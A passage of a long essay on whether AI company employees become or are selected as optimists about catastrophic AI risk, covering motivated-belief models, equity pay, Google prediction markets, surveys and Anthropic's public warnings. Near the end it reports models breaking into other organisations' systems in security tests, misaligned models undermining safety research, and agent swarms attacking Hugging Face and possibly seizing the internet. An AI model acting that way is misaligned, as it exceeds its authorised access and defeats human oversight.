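| What she expects if she denies it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Comfort she gains by denying it | 1 | 2.2 |

The figure of 0.4 applies if she, like her colleagues, always explains bad news away. She knows she does this, so she learns nothing from an absence of bad news and relies on the original odds, which give 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Someone who is usually honest with herself can trust good news completely, so denial would give her 1.

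Denial also does her practical harm, because she goes on working. Her own share of the damage is 0.2, and if her effort takes away another 0.02, she loses 0.22 whatever her colleagues do. If a unit of comfort matters to her 0.15 times as much as a unit of actual gain or loss, denial among realistic colleagues gives her comfort worth 0.15, which is less than she loses. Among colleagues in denial, it gives her comfort worth 0.33, which is more than she loses. So whether she faces the facts or denies them can depend on the company she works in, even when the evidence is the same.

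In general, let *q* be the chance beforehand that the project is sound, *H* and *L* its values if it is sound or flawed, and *a* the share of the outcome that depends on a person's own work. A group can settle into either realism or denial if

(1 − *q*)(*H* − *L*) < (1 − *a*)(−*L*)

and its members care about comfort neither too little nor too much. The right-hand side is the harm that other people's denial does to each member. In the example, 0.6 is less than 1.8, and either outcome is possible if comfort has a weight between 0.10 and 0.22. If each person's own work accounted for 90% of what happened to them, the right-hand side would fall to 0.2, and the team could no longer go either way.

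Bénabou expects collective denial mainly where a new and complex technology usually pays off but could occasionally be disastrous, and where pensions, reputations or specialised skills make it hard for people to leave. A frontier AI company fits both conditions, and unvested shares make leaving even harder. People may stay exposed even when they could get out. Bénabou notes that employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had on average 58% of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never moved the money, although they could have done so at nearly any time.

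Leaders have more influence than other members of the group, because their decisions affect the staff more than the staff's decisions affect them. If a chief executive ignores a warning, everyone below has more to fear from believing it. In the model, realism and denial therefore both spread from the top.

There is little direct evidence for any of this. Bénabou wrote that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm or market. He relied partly on investigations of famous disasters, which are a biased sample, and partly on an early version of the study of mortgage managers' houses. The model is also hard to refute, because it allows the same group to be realistic or deluded. Nor does it settle how a group reacts when the news gets worse. Very bad news can shock people out of denial, but it can also push a realistic group into denial if its members' fates are closely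 tied.

### A researcher who cannot stop a race

A researcher at one of several companies racing to build superintelligence may begin to suspect that the race will end in catastrophe. If she resigns or slows down, her colleagues and the other companies will carry on. Their work makes the truth more frightening, as in Bénabou's model, and she can do very little about it.

Feeling powerless can encourage denial even without a group. Schwardmann (2017), in *Motivated Health Risk Denial and Preventative Health Care Investments*, applies Brunnermeier and Parker's idea to people at risk of a disease. They can take a precaution whose cost, mostly in effort and discomfort, is equally likely to be anything from zero to *C*. If there is no price to pay on top of that, the risk they end up believing in is

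believed risk = [*θ* − *sC* / (*e*²*L*)] / (1 − *s*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here *θ* is the true risk, *L* the loss from falling ill, *e* the chance that the precaution works, and *s* the weight people give to hope and fear compared with what actually happens.

In an example with a true risk of 10%, a loss of 100, a maximum cost of 20 and a weight of 0.1, people believe the risk is 8.9% if the precaution always works. They believe it is 2.2% if the precaution works half the time, and zero if it works 40% of the time. Their beliefs differ because people who can do less about a danger gain less from knowing how large it is.

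In the formula, a larger loss makes people more realistic, which partly supports the intuition that extinction is too serious for anyone to deceive themselves about. But the effectiveness of their precautions matters more, because it is squared. If one researcher's precautions are a thousand times less effective than the whole industry's, the loss has to be a million times larger to keep her equally realistic.

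Few researchers are that powerless. They can warn the public, persuade a manager or move to safety research, and anyone who seriously considers those options has more use for an accurate estimate. The theory also implies that a chief executive who can delay a model should see the danger more clearly than an engineer who can't. Rush fits the theory poorly, since he could have stayed ashore but was still confident. A better test would compare safety evaluators who can block a release with equally well-informed colleagues who can only advise.

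### Why worthless shares don't remove the incentive

AI companies pay people long before any catastrophe would happen. An engineer who thinks there is a 10% chance of disaster in 2035 can still buy a house with shares that vest in 2027 and live in it for years. If she accepts the danger, she will also spend those years afraid. In Bénabou's model, a longer wait makes hope and dread matter more relative to the final outcome. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should therefore gain less from denial than someone who expects it in twenty.

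Extinction would make cash and houses as worthless as shares, so an employee with $10 million in shares would lose no more from it than if she had $10 million in the bank. But her shares would also lose value if governments or customers decided AI was too dangerous and her company couldn't sell it. The shares therefore give her more reason to hope that nobody finds a serious danger than to hope that none exists. Either hope would make her welcome a reassuring test result and look hard for faults in an alarming one.

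Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, argue that people have more reason to deceive themselves after bad news when they own more of something they can't easily sell, including specialised skills. A choice can also give someone a stake. *Priors and Desires*, a paper on a related theory, gives the example of a picnic. The weather matters to someone only if they go, so deciding to go makes an optimist more hopeful about the weather. Joining an AI company might affect someone's view of AI in the same way.

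However, people could build dangerous AI without deceiving themselves. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet, which she thinks has a 1% chance of threatening humanity. Cancelling it would badly damage her career. Even if she valued humanity's future ten times as much as her career, avoiding a 1% risk would be worth only a tenth of a career to her. Most of the harm from extinction would fall on other people, and she may expect a competitor to deploy a similar model anyway. She could therefore go ahead even if her belief about the danger were accurate.

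An AI builder who came to believe that her work might cause a catastrophe would have to think of herself as someone who risked billions of lives for her career. Believing that the risk is negligible would spare her the guilt. Guilt may explain more of the difference between builders and outsiders than fear does. Outsiders would also die in a catastrophe and have even less power to prevent it, so if fear were the only motive, they should be in denial too. Guilt affects mainly the people who do the work. It can't account for all AI optimism, though, since a builder can also relieve it by believing that her company makes a catastrophe less likely.

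### Whether people can choose what to believe

An obvious objection is that people can't believe something just because it would benefit them. If someone offered you a million dollars to believe that Paris is in Spain, you couldn't do it. The worker with the safety equipment would also have to know that the true risk is 10% to work out that he should believe it is 4%, and then forget the true figure. The economist Bryan Caplan, a former student of Dickens, writes on Econlib that the model's fully rational people deliberately choose to be irrational.

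Brunnermeier and Parker reply that nobody does this calculation consciously. They suggest that people may begin with a hopeful guess and think harder about it only when a mistake would have serious consequences. On this account, a person can end up with a false belief by stopping checking too early, without ever having to give up a true one.

Bénabou and Tirole describe other ways people arrive at a comfortable belief without choosing it directly. One is to avoid unwelcome information. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, refuse an accurate test even when it is free and anonymous, and investors check their portfolios more often on days when the market has risen. An engineer who would never decide to believe that a model is safe might still put off reading an incident report. People also treat their own behaviour as evidence. A patient may take on strenuous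 activities partly to prove that nothing is wrong, and an AI researcher might reassure herself that she wouldn't be doing this job if it were really dangerous.

Faulty memory can also help people believe what pays. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people took a short intelligence test and were paid two months later to recall how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right than the reverse. When shown questions they had never seen, 56% remembered answering them correctly and 9% remembered getting them wrong.

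Someone who knows she has a selective memory can correct for it only partly, because she still doesn't know what she has forgotten. Suppose good news arrives 80% of the time and she forgets half of the bad news. When she can't recall any bad news, the correct probability that all is well is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Even if she calculates this, she will be 89% confident that all is well when she has received bad news and forgotten it.

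These habits don't distort every belief equally. Bénabou reports that people respond too weakly to bad news about their intelligence or looks, but that this bias disappears when experimenters assign them a rank at random. Barron similarly found that people judged news about possible winnings fairly. People seem to protect their opinion of themselves more than their expectations of money, so AI builders may be more biased about whether their work is doing good than about whether their shares will rise.

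## Whether optimists join AI companies or AI companies make optimists

Selection can make an AI company's staff more optimistic than other experts even if none of them has deceived themselves. People who think AI is safe may be more willing to work there, the company may prefer to hire them, or they may stay while others leave. Alternatively, the job itself may have made them optimistic. The random-assignment experiments show that a role can change people's beliefs, but they don't measure how much of the optimism at AI companies arises this way.

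Suppose a field has 1,000 engineers, and a company offers every one of them a job. The more they worry about catastrophe, the less likely they are to accept.

| Engineer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe | Number in the field | Share who accept | Number hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| 10% | 400 | 25% | 100 |
| 40% | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The average estimate is 12.8% across the whole field, 5.8% among the 310 people who take the job, and 15.9% among the 690 who don't. In a survey, outsiders would appear nearly three times as worried as the staff, even though nobody has changed their mind. If half of the ten most worried employees later resign, the staff average drops to 5.2%.

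This gap is bigger than a role alone would produce, judging by the experiments. If everyone in the field became as biased as the buyers' agents in the E-Settle experiment, the average would fall from 12.8% to about 9%. The acceptance rates are invented, so the example can't show that selection matters more than the role at real companies, but it does show that selection can have a large effect without extreme assumptions.

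The LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* describes a company that hires only people who think the risk of extinction is low enough to accept. If the true risk is 10% and people's guesses vary, everyone inside will sincerely but wrongly think the gamble is worth taking. A commenter who writes as a member of OpenAI's staff calls selective hiring "very real" and says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that some who do join leave because of the stress.

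The same commenter guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff don't take the risk of extinction seriously, and says that for most people "their job is just a job". This is one employee's impression of a large company, but it suggests that some staff may have no considered view of catastrophe, in which case neither hiring nor pay has made them optimists. Accusations of bias tend to overlook this possibility.

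### Why people overrate what they choose

Optimists can end up at AI companies even if the companies don't prefer them. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that even perfectly rational people tend to be too optimistic about what they choose to do, as long as they start with different opinions. Someone who picks the option that looks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one she has overrated than one she has underrated.

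Suppose an engineer can join either of two AI companies, and each has a 50% chance of making the world safer. She is equally likely to estimate each company's chance at 40% or 60%, and she joins the one she rates higher. Three times in four, she rates at least one company at 60%, so her estimate for the company she joins averages 55%. With ten companies to choose from, she would almost certainly overrate at least one, and the average would be very close to 60%. She ends up too optimistic on average about the company she joins, even though her individual estimates are as likely to be too low as too high and she has no wish to believe anything in particular.

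In Van den Steen's model, people also expect to do better than others, and they credit their successes to their own choices while blaming failures on outside causes. That fits the belief that one's own company makes the outcome better. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion finds it worrying that people at so many AI companies each think their own would use its power better than whichever company replaced it. If the staff of two rivals each think theirs is the safer one, at least one group is wrong. Their choice of where to work could have produced this disagreement even if none of them owned shares.

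### How pay attracts optimists

Paying employees in shares can also help select for optimists. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked why companies give options to middle managers, who can do little to move the share price. They considered three explanations: options make people work harder, attract people who are optimistic about the company, or make it expensive to leave. For each, they calculated what would have to be true for companies' actual option grants to make sense.

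The first explanation, that options make employees work harder, failed badly. Options are risky, so employees want extra pay for accepting them, and at many companies that extra pay would have cost far more than any additional effort was worth. The second explanation, that options appeal to employees who are optimistic about the company's shares, did much better. A fairly cautious employee who expected the shares to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the salary and options on offer to a cash salary that cost the employer the same.

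Suppose a company offers an employee an option to buy a share, worth $100 today, at that same price in four years. If the shares rise 25% a year, they will reach $244 and the option will be worth $144. If they rise 8% a year, they will reach $136 and it will be worth $36. An employee who is sure of the first forecast values the option four times as highly as one who is sure of the second, so the same offer is much more attractive to the optimist.

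Oyer and Schaefer didn't measure what employees believed, and the third explanation, that options help companies keep their staff, also fitted the data. But Bergman and Jenter found that companies use broad option plans when their employees are likely to be too optimistic about the shares. Google used the trade-off between shares and salary to choose recruits. Its former head of personnel, quoted in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, wrote that only "risk-seeking, entrepreneurial types" would accept a pay cut of up to $100,000.

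All this concerns optimism about AI's commercial prospects, which a person can hold while fearing a catastrophe. But paying in equity may also keep out some people who are worried about safety, because an engineer who thinks AI will soon look so dangerous that governments stop it would put little value on the shares.

Anthropic seems to be trying to select in the opposite direction. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that they had answered honestly and "would not be happy".

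Anthropic's candidates only have to say the right thing, whereas Google's recruits had to give up salary. Some Anthropic candidates reportedly spend more than $4,000 on coaches to prepare them. The question also tests whether someone would accept a loss for safety, not whether they judge the danger accurately. An engineer could honestly say she would accept worthless shares if AI proved too dangerous, while being confident that it never will.

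### How funding can bias a field without corrupting anyone

Companies can also change opinion among researchers they don't employ. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner modelled this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017). The scientists in their model are honest but use different methods, some of which happen to make a company's product look good. The company funds the scientists who use those methods. With more money, these scientists publish more, and because universities reward productive researchers, their methods spread. The field becomes biased even though nobody has altered a result or an opinion to please the company.

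In one historical example, some researchers judged a group of drugs for irregular heartbeats by whether they suppressed the irregular beats, which they did. When a large trial in the 1980s counted deaths instead, it found that two of the drugs led to more deaths than a placebo did. A drug company that funded only the first kind of research could have kept getting favourable results from researchers who sincerely believed them.

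Something similar could happen in AI if companies mostly funded academics who measure how often today's models refuse dangerous requests, and seldom funded those who ask whether anyone could control a much more capable model. Nobody seems to have tested whether this has happened. Holman and Bruner also warn that independent grants could make the bias worse if funders award them on past productivity, because the researchers industry favoured will have published the most.

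### Google's internal betting markets

The best evidence on whether optimism changes inside a technology company comes from Google. Between 2005 and 2007, its employees could bet play money on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) analyses the results. Cowgill helped set up the markets while working at Google.

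Each bet paid one unit if a given outcome occurred, so a price of 0.70 meant traders collectively gave the outcome about a 70% chance. If outcomes at that price happened only 60% of the time, the traders had been too optimistic. Their play money became tickets in a raffle with $10,000 of prizes each quarter, which gave them a modest reason to bet on what they really expected.

In Google's internal prediction markets, prices were too high for outcomes that were good for the company. Most of this optimism was about projects finishing on schedule, and traders weren't too optimistic about outside events. There was almost no bias at Koch Industries, an industrial company whose staff bet on things like commodity prices and elections. These employees seem to have been more optimistic about their own company's work than about the world in general.

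*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) reported that in Google's internal prediction markets, people assigned to a project, and their friends, were especially likely to bet that it would succeed. They may have believed it, or they may have wanted to impress their managers, since Google displayed the market prices on the home page of its internal website. Employees who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to bet alike. This could be because optimism spreads between neighbours, or because they hear the same news.

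#### New recruits and share prices

New recruits at Google made more optimistic bets than longer-serving staff. Most of the recruits had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they hadn't yet learned that deadlines at Google were goals rather than forecasts. The company advised staff to set targets they would meet only 65% of the time. Engineers who had been at headquarters longer were less optimistic, and their bets made more money.

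If shares were the main cause of optimism, one would expect the opposite pattern. Google gave smaller grants as it grew, so the engineers who had been there longest generally had the most shares. People seem instead to have arrived too optimistic and become realistic as they watched projects run late. But the comparison is between different people, so the early recruits may have been more realistic from the start, or the most optimistic of them may have left.

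The same problem arises within the markets. The optimistic bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period, partly because people who had lost money stopped betting. Their exit would have made prices more accurate even if no trader had learned anything.

Share prices provide a cleaner test, because a company can't replace its workforce overnight and hardly anyone can predict tomorrow's share price. When Google's shares rose 2% in a day, a fairly ordinary movement, traders priced good outcomes for the company 3 to 4 percentage points higher. The increase disappeared within two days. A sensible response to good news about Google should have lasted, so Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute the increase to mood.

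A study of stock compensation at Google found that employees were slightly more satisfied with their jobs on days when the shares rose, especially if they had larger grants. Employees with large shareholdings responded more strongly than others to Google's share price, but not to the stock market as a whole. Google didn't hand out grants at random, so the people who received the most might have been more excitable to begin with, but a personality test showed no sign of that.

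Together, these results are good evidence that a company's fortunes can change its employees' beliefs, though in this case the change was small and very brief. They also suggest that experience reduces optimism, at least where people soon find out whether they were right, as Google's traders did at the end of the quarter. An AI researcher may learn just as quickly that her projects run late, but she gets no similar feedback about catastrophe, so any optimism about it that she brought to the job could last her whole career.

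### What AI researchers think, by employer

If AI companies attract optimists or create them, surveys should find their staff less worried than academics. The evidence is limited. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had invited. They rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

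| Statement | Academics | Industry staff | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Human-level or better AI is too far away to worry about | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

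Industry staff were more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as we would expect if the charge were true. But the averages are consistent with only 14 industry respondents, and if four of them had each chosen an answer one step lower, the gap with academics would have almost disappeared. Academics were more dismissive of the last three statements. "Industry" also covers any company, so these respondents may have had little in common with staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

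Safety researchers stand out much more clearly, though there were apparently only seven of them. Most had come through an AI safety fellowship, which people apply for because they are already worried. Selection probably explains much of their answers, and a critic who uses it to explain away the optimists' views should apply it to the safety researchers too.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey, with 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities or in the public sector to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is the best survey evidence for a difference between employers, but the question was about the public's worries. A researcher might agree because she thinks catastrophe is unlikely, or because she thinks people worry about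 the wrong things.

The survey also asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI. Company staff were more likely than academics to name hype (7% to 4%) and job losses (9% to 7%). The concern about hype doesn't seem to fit with commercial optimism. But hardly any company staff named environmental damage, compared with 2% of academics. Working for companies that use enormous amounts of electricity may give staff a reason to overlook this harm, or people who care about the environment may avoid those companies.

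Both surveys use academics as the comparison group, and academics who study AI are themselves a selected group. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a separate poll. Researchers know more than the public, but they have also chosen to spend their careers on AI. Comparing one group of AI researchers with another can't detect any optimism that led both groups into the field. Fewer than 8% of those invited replied, so the respondents were also self-selected.

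#### Interviews at frontier companies

Neither survey reports separate results for staff at frontier companies. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at those companies, four who used to, and nine academics. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research and so help build their own successors.

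The company researchers took this possibility more seriously than the academics did. Most of them saw a fairly clear path to it, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Twenty of the 25 named it among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the company researchers said they discussed such scenarios at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics described a culture in which raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

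The people with the most money at stake were more impressed by what AI might do, and in this respect no less worried about the danger. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that pay makes people dismiss any alarming idea. But the belief that AI will soon be extremely powerful also helps a company attract investors, and some of the sceptics pointed out that frontier companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

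The interviews also contain evidence for selection. Company researchers mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the frontier companies. One former employee explained insiders' optimism differently, saying that they had watched progress first-hand and seen one objection after another turn out to be wrong. If that is right, working at the company changed their beliefs by showing them evidence, and their new beliefs may be more accurate than their old ones.

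The four former employees had mixed views on how clear the path was. Former employees could in principle show whether beliefs change once the pay stops, but four is too few, they may still own shares, and those who left because of their views probably already held unusual ones.

### Who leaves

Departures make a company more optimistic in the same way hiring does. If 19 members of a team put the risk at 5% and the twentieth puts it at 70%, the team's average is about 8%. When the twentieth resigns, the average falls to 5%, and the remaining members may notice that they all agree.

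Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on AI's dangers before joining OpenAI in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to The New York Times, he thought there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise it. Vox revealed in May 2024 that people who refused could lose their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth.

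OpenAI soon released former employees from the promise and said it wouldn't cancel anyone's vested shares, so he seems to have kept them. But he had made his decision expecting to lose them, so two years of accumulating equity evidently hadn't eased his worries. He is only one person, and we know about him because he did something unusual. Colleagues whose worries faded as their shares vested would have had no reason to resign or talk to a reporter.

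The exit agreements also affected what the public heard. Staff who stayed could praise OpenAI, while those who had left in alarm had to keep quiet or give up a large part of their savings. Even if everyone willing to talk was sincere, an outsider who listened to them all would have thought OpenAI's past and present staff were more optimistic than they were.

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic, but according to Axios he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. His warning was about AI companies in general, so if customers or governments had acted on it, his OpenAI shares would probably have lost value too. This weakens the suspicion that he stood to gain from damaging a rival. On balance the shares make his warning slightly more credible, though they also show that he was less free of financial interests than the loss of his Anthropic equity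 might suggest.

He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared what competition would push it to do later. A colleague who had seen the same things could have decided to stay. After he left, Anthropic's staff were slightly less worried on average, although the views of those who remained had not changed.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Researchers would learn much more from a yearly staff survey if it began before people joined. An outside researcher could survey everyone who receives a job offer and follow up every year, even with those who decline or later leave. The answers could help show whether optimists join AI companies or the companies make people optimistic.

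| When researchers ask | If the company only attracts optimists | If the company only makes optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone starts work | People who accept are already less worried than people who decline | Both groups are equally worried |
| Two years later | The gap between the groups is about the same | Those who accepted have become less worried |
| Just after an unexpected jump in the share price | No change | Staff are less worried, especially those with the most shares |

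If the staff became less worried over two years, they might have learned something reassuring. Comparing colleagues who joined a year apart, and so hold very different numbers of shares, would help distinguish learning from wishful thinking. The test using share prices would be the quickest to run, because Anthropic's shares have already risen by far more in a day than the 2% that affected Google's traders.

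Both explanations could well be true, and the first could lead to the second. If denial spreads among colleagues, as in Bénabou's model, a company that starts by hiring optimists may make its few worried recruits more optimistic too.

The answer affects how to weigh what AI staff say. If they were optimists before they joined, a listener can correct for this selection by also asking people who chose to work elsewhere, and has no special reason to think that any one employee has become a worse judge since joining. If working there made them optimists, the views of even someone who was careful and independent before joining need discounting, and what she wrote then may be a better guide than what she says now.

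Whether AI companies attract optimists or create them also affects what a company should do. Hiring more people who are worried about AI would help if companies attract optimists, but would help less if the new hires grew calmer once they owned shares. Pay reform might change the outlook even of a company that only attracts optimists, because people who expect the share price to soar would have less reason to apply, but this would take several years.

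## AI builders who warn of catastrophe and keep building

Many of the people with the most to gain from AI say that it could kill everyone. Anthropic's leaders and staff have made some of the most alarming statements in the industry, even though each co-founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion just after the company's listing, according to NPR. One would not expect such statements from them if money made builders underrate the danger.

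In its prospectus, filed in October 2026, Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The company told investors that AI could threaten humanity's existence and that people inside Anthropic worry about this too (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

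Anthropic's staff were blunter in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with Coxon, and that two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, but he didn't propose that anyone stop training models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

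*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some sceptics think the warnings are marketing, meant to make AI products seem all-powerful. Quartz read an essay that Amodei published in January partly as "a positioning statement". The warnings have probably helped with recruitment, since The State of AI notes that Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, but warnings can be good for business and still be sincere. A company that only wanted to look powerful would hardly want its head of alignment science to say that it has no plan for controlling superintelligence. It would also have no reason to tone the warnings down for investors, as the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

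### The belief that pays

Critics can accept that the warnings are sincere and still argue that incentives bias builders toward optimism. A builder who thinks AI is unsafe can still justify building it if she believes the world is better off than if she left it to others. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" (quoted by Lawfare). When Coxon resigned, he said this same belief was why his colleagues keep racing despite understanding the stakes.

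Whether a company that warns of catastrophe should keep building depends on how much it changes the risk, rather than on how large the risk is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the company closes. Staying open lowers the risk by 3 percentage points by persuading rivals to be more careful, but raises it by 4 by speeding up the race. The risk is then 21%, so the company should close. If its founder thinks the reduction is 4 points and the increase is 3, she will wrongly conclude that staying open lowers the risk to 19%, and she will keep building while sounding as alarmed as anyone else.

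The debaters in the tournament experiments shifted by about 3 points after fifteen minutes of preparation. A bias that small could easily reverse a decision this close. Nobody can measure either effect, so the founder has little chance of discovering her mistake.

The belief is that others will build AI anyway, that one's own company is more careful, that leading the field brings influence, and that the company will stop if it has to.

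### "Others will build it anyway"

Anthropic couldn't end AI development by closing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's co-founders, wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

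But companies also react to one another, so a company that joins a race because it looks inevitable speeds it up. Coxon accuses Anthropic of largely starting the latest race, to build AI that improves itself, for this reason. He says OpenAI had to drop projects such as its video generator, Sora, to keep up, according to 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had announced in October 2025 that it wanted an automated AI researcher by 2028, so it already had this goal, though competition may have made it hurry.

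The industry's history partly supports Coxon. In 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was probably impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that year. In 2021 a group who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left to found Anthropic. Both groups added a competitor to a race they thought would happen without them.

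The claim that others will build it also depends on whether governments could agree to stop them. Coxon says Anthropic's leaders distrust the American and Chinese governments too much to believe in a deal. Amodei's plan does include coordination with China "to the extent this is possible", but he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the United States should instead pause AI research as soon as it can, partly to convince China that it is serious, and resume only if China seems determined to race regardless.

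A builder who warns of catastrophe has an interest in being pessimistic about a treaty to stop AI development. If a treaty is hopeless and her rivals are unstoppable, she would give up a fortune by quitting and save nobody. If a treaty is possible, she may have to stop, and her work in the meantime could be making it harder to reach. That is a reason to check her pessimism about diplomacy as carefully as an optimist's confidence about alignment. She could still be right, since few governments have ever agreed to give up a technology this valuable.

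### "We are more careful"

Anthropic can point to things it has done at some cost. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which could have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic is still fighting that label in court and has warned investors that the dispute may drive customers away. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have accepted the military's terms. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

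Anthropic's critics think its reputation for safety is undeserved. The day before the company's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, using "safety branding" to win over investors and staff, and quietly weakening its safety pledges. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

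The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. Nate Soares thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, is a leader of a movement to speed up AI development. Some also have business interests in AI. Verdon runs a company that designs AI chips, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. But most of the well-known signatories are professors, writers and campaigners with no such stake, and an accusation about broken pledges is as easy to check when it comes from a competitor as when it comes from anyone else.

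Warning of a technology's dangers while building it isn't enough to show bad faith on Anthropic's part, since a well-meaning company would do the same if the four claims are true. Critics have a stronger case when they argue that Anthropic isn't careful enough, whatever its rivals are like. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what is needed. He thinks Anthropic's approach could succeed if safety mainly requires competence and good intentions, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder.

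Former employees told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew past 5,000 people. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

Being more careful than its rivals helps a company hire and sell, so a builder benefits from believing that her company is the most careful. She gains nothing by comparing it with a stricter standard, such as the one engineers apply to bridges. A biased builder might therefore be right that her company is more careful than its rivals but never ask whether it is careful enough.

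### "Being at the frontier buys influence"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, because rivals have more reason to copy the leader.

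Some independent evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a policy that tied its safety measures to how dangerous its models were becoming. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies by May 2024. Governments were asking companies for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason they did.

Amodei concedes that a leading company also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the strategy has worked overall, but he is judging his own record, and he doesn't estimate how much the strategy has sped up AI or how much safety the world has gained in return. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

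AI builders who have influence may not use it well. Mowshowitz examined a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written and concluded that it wasn't clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

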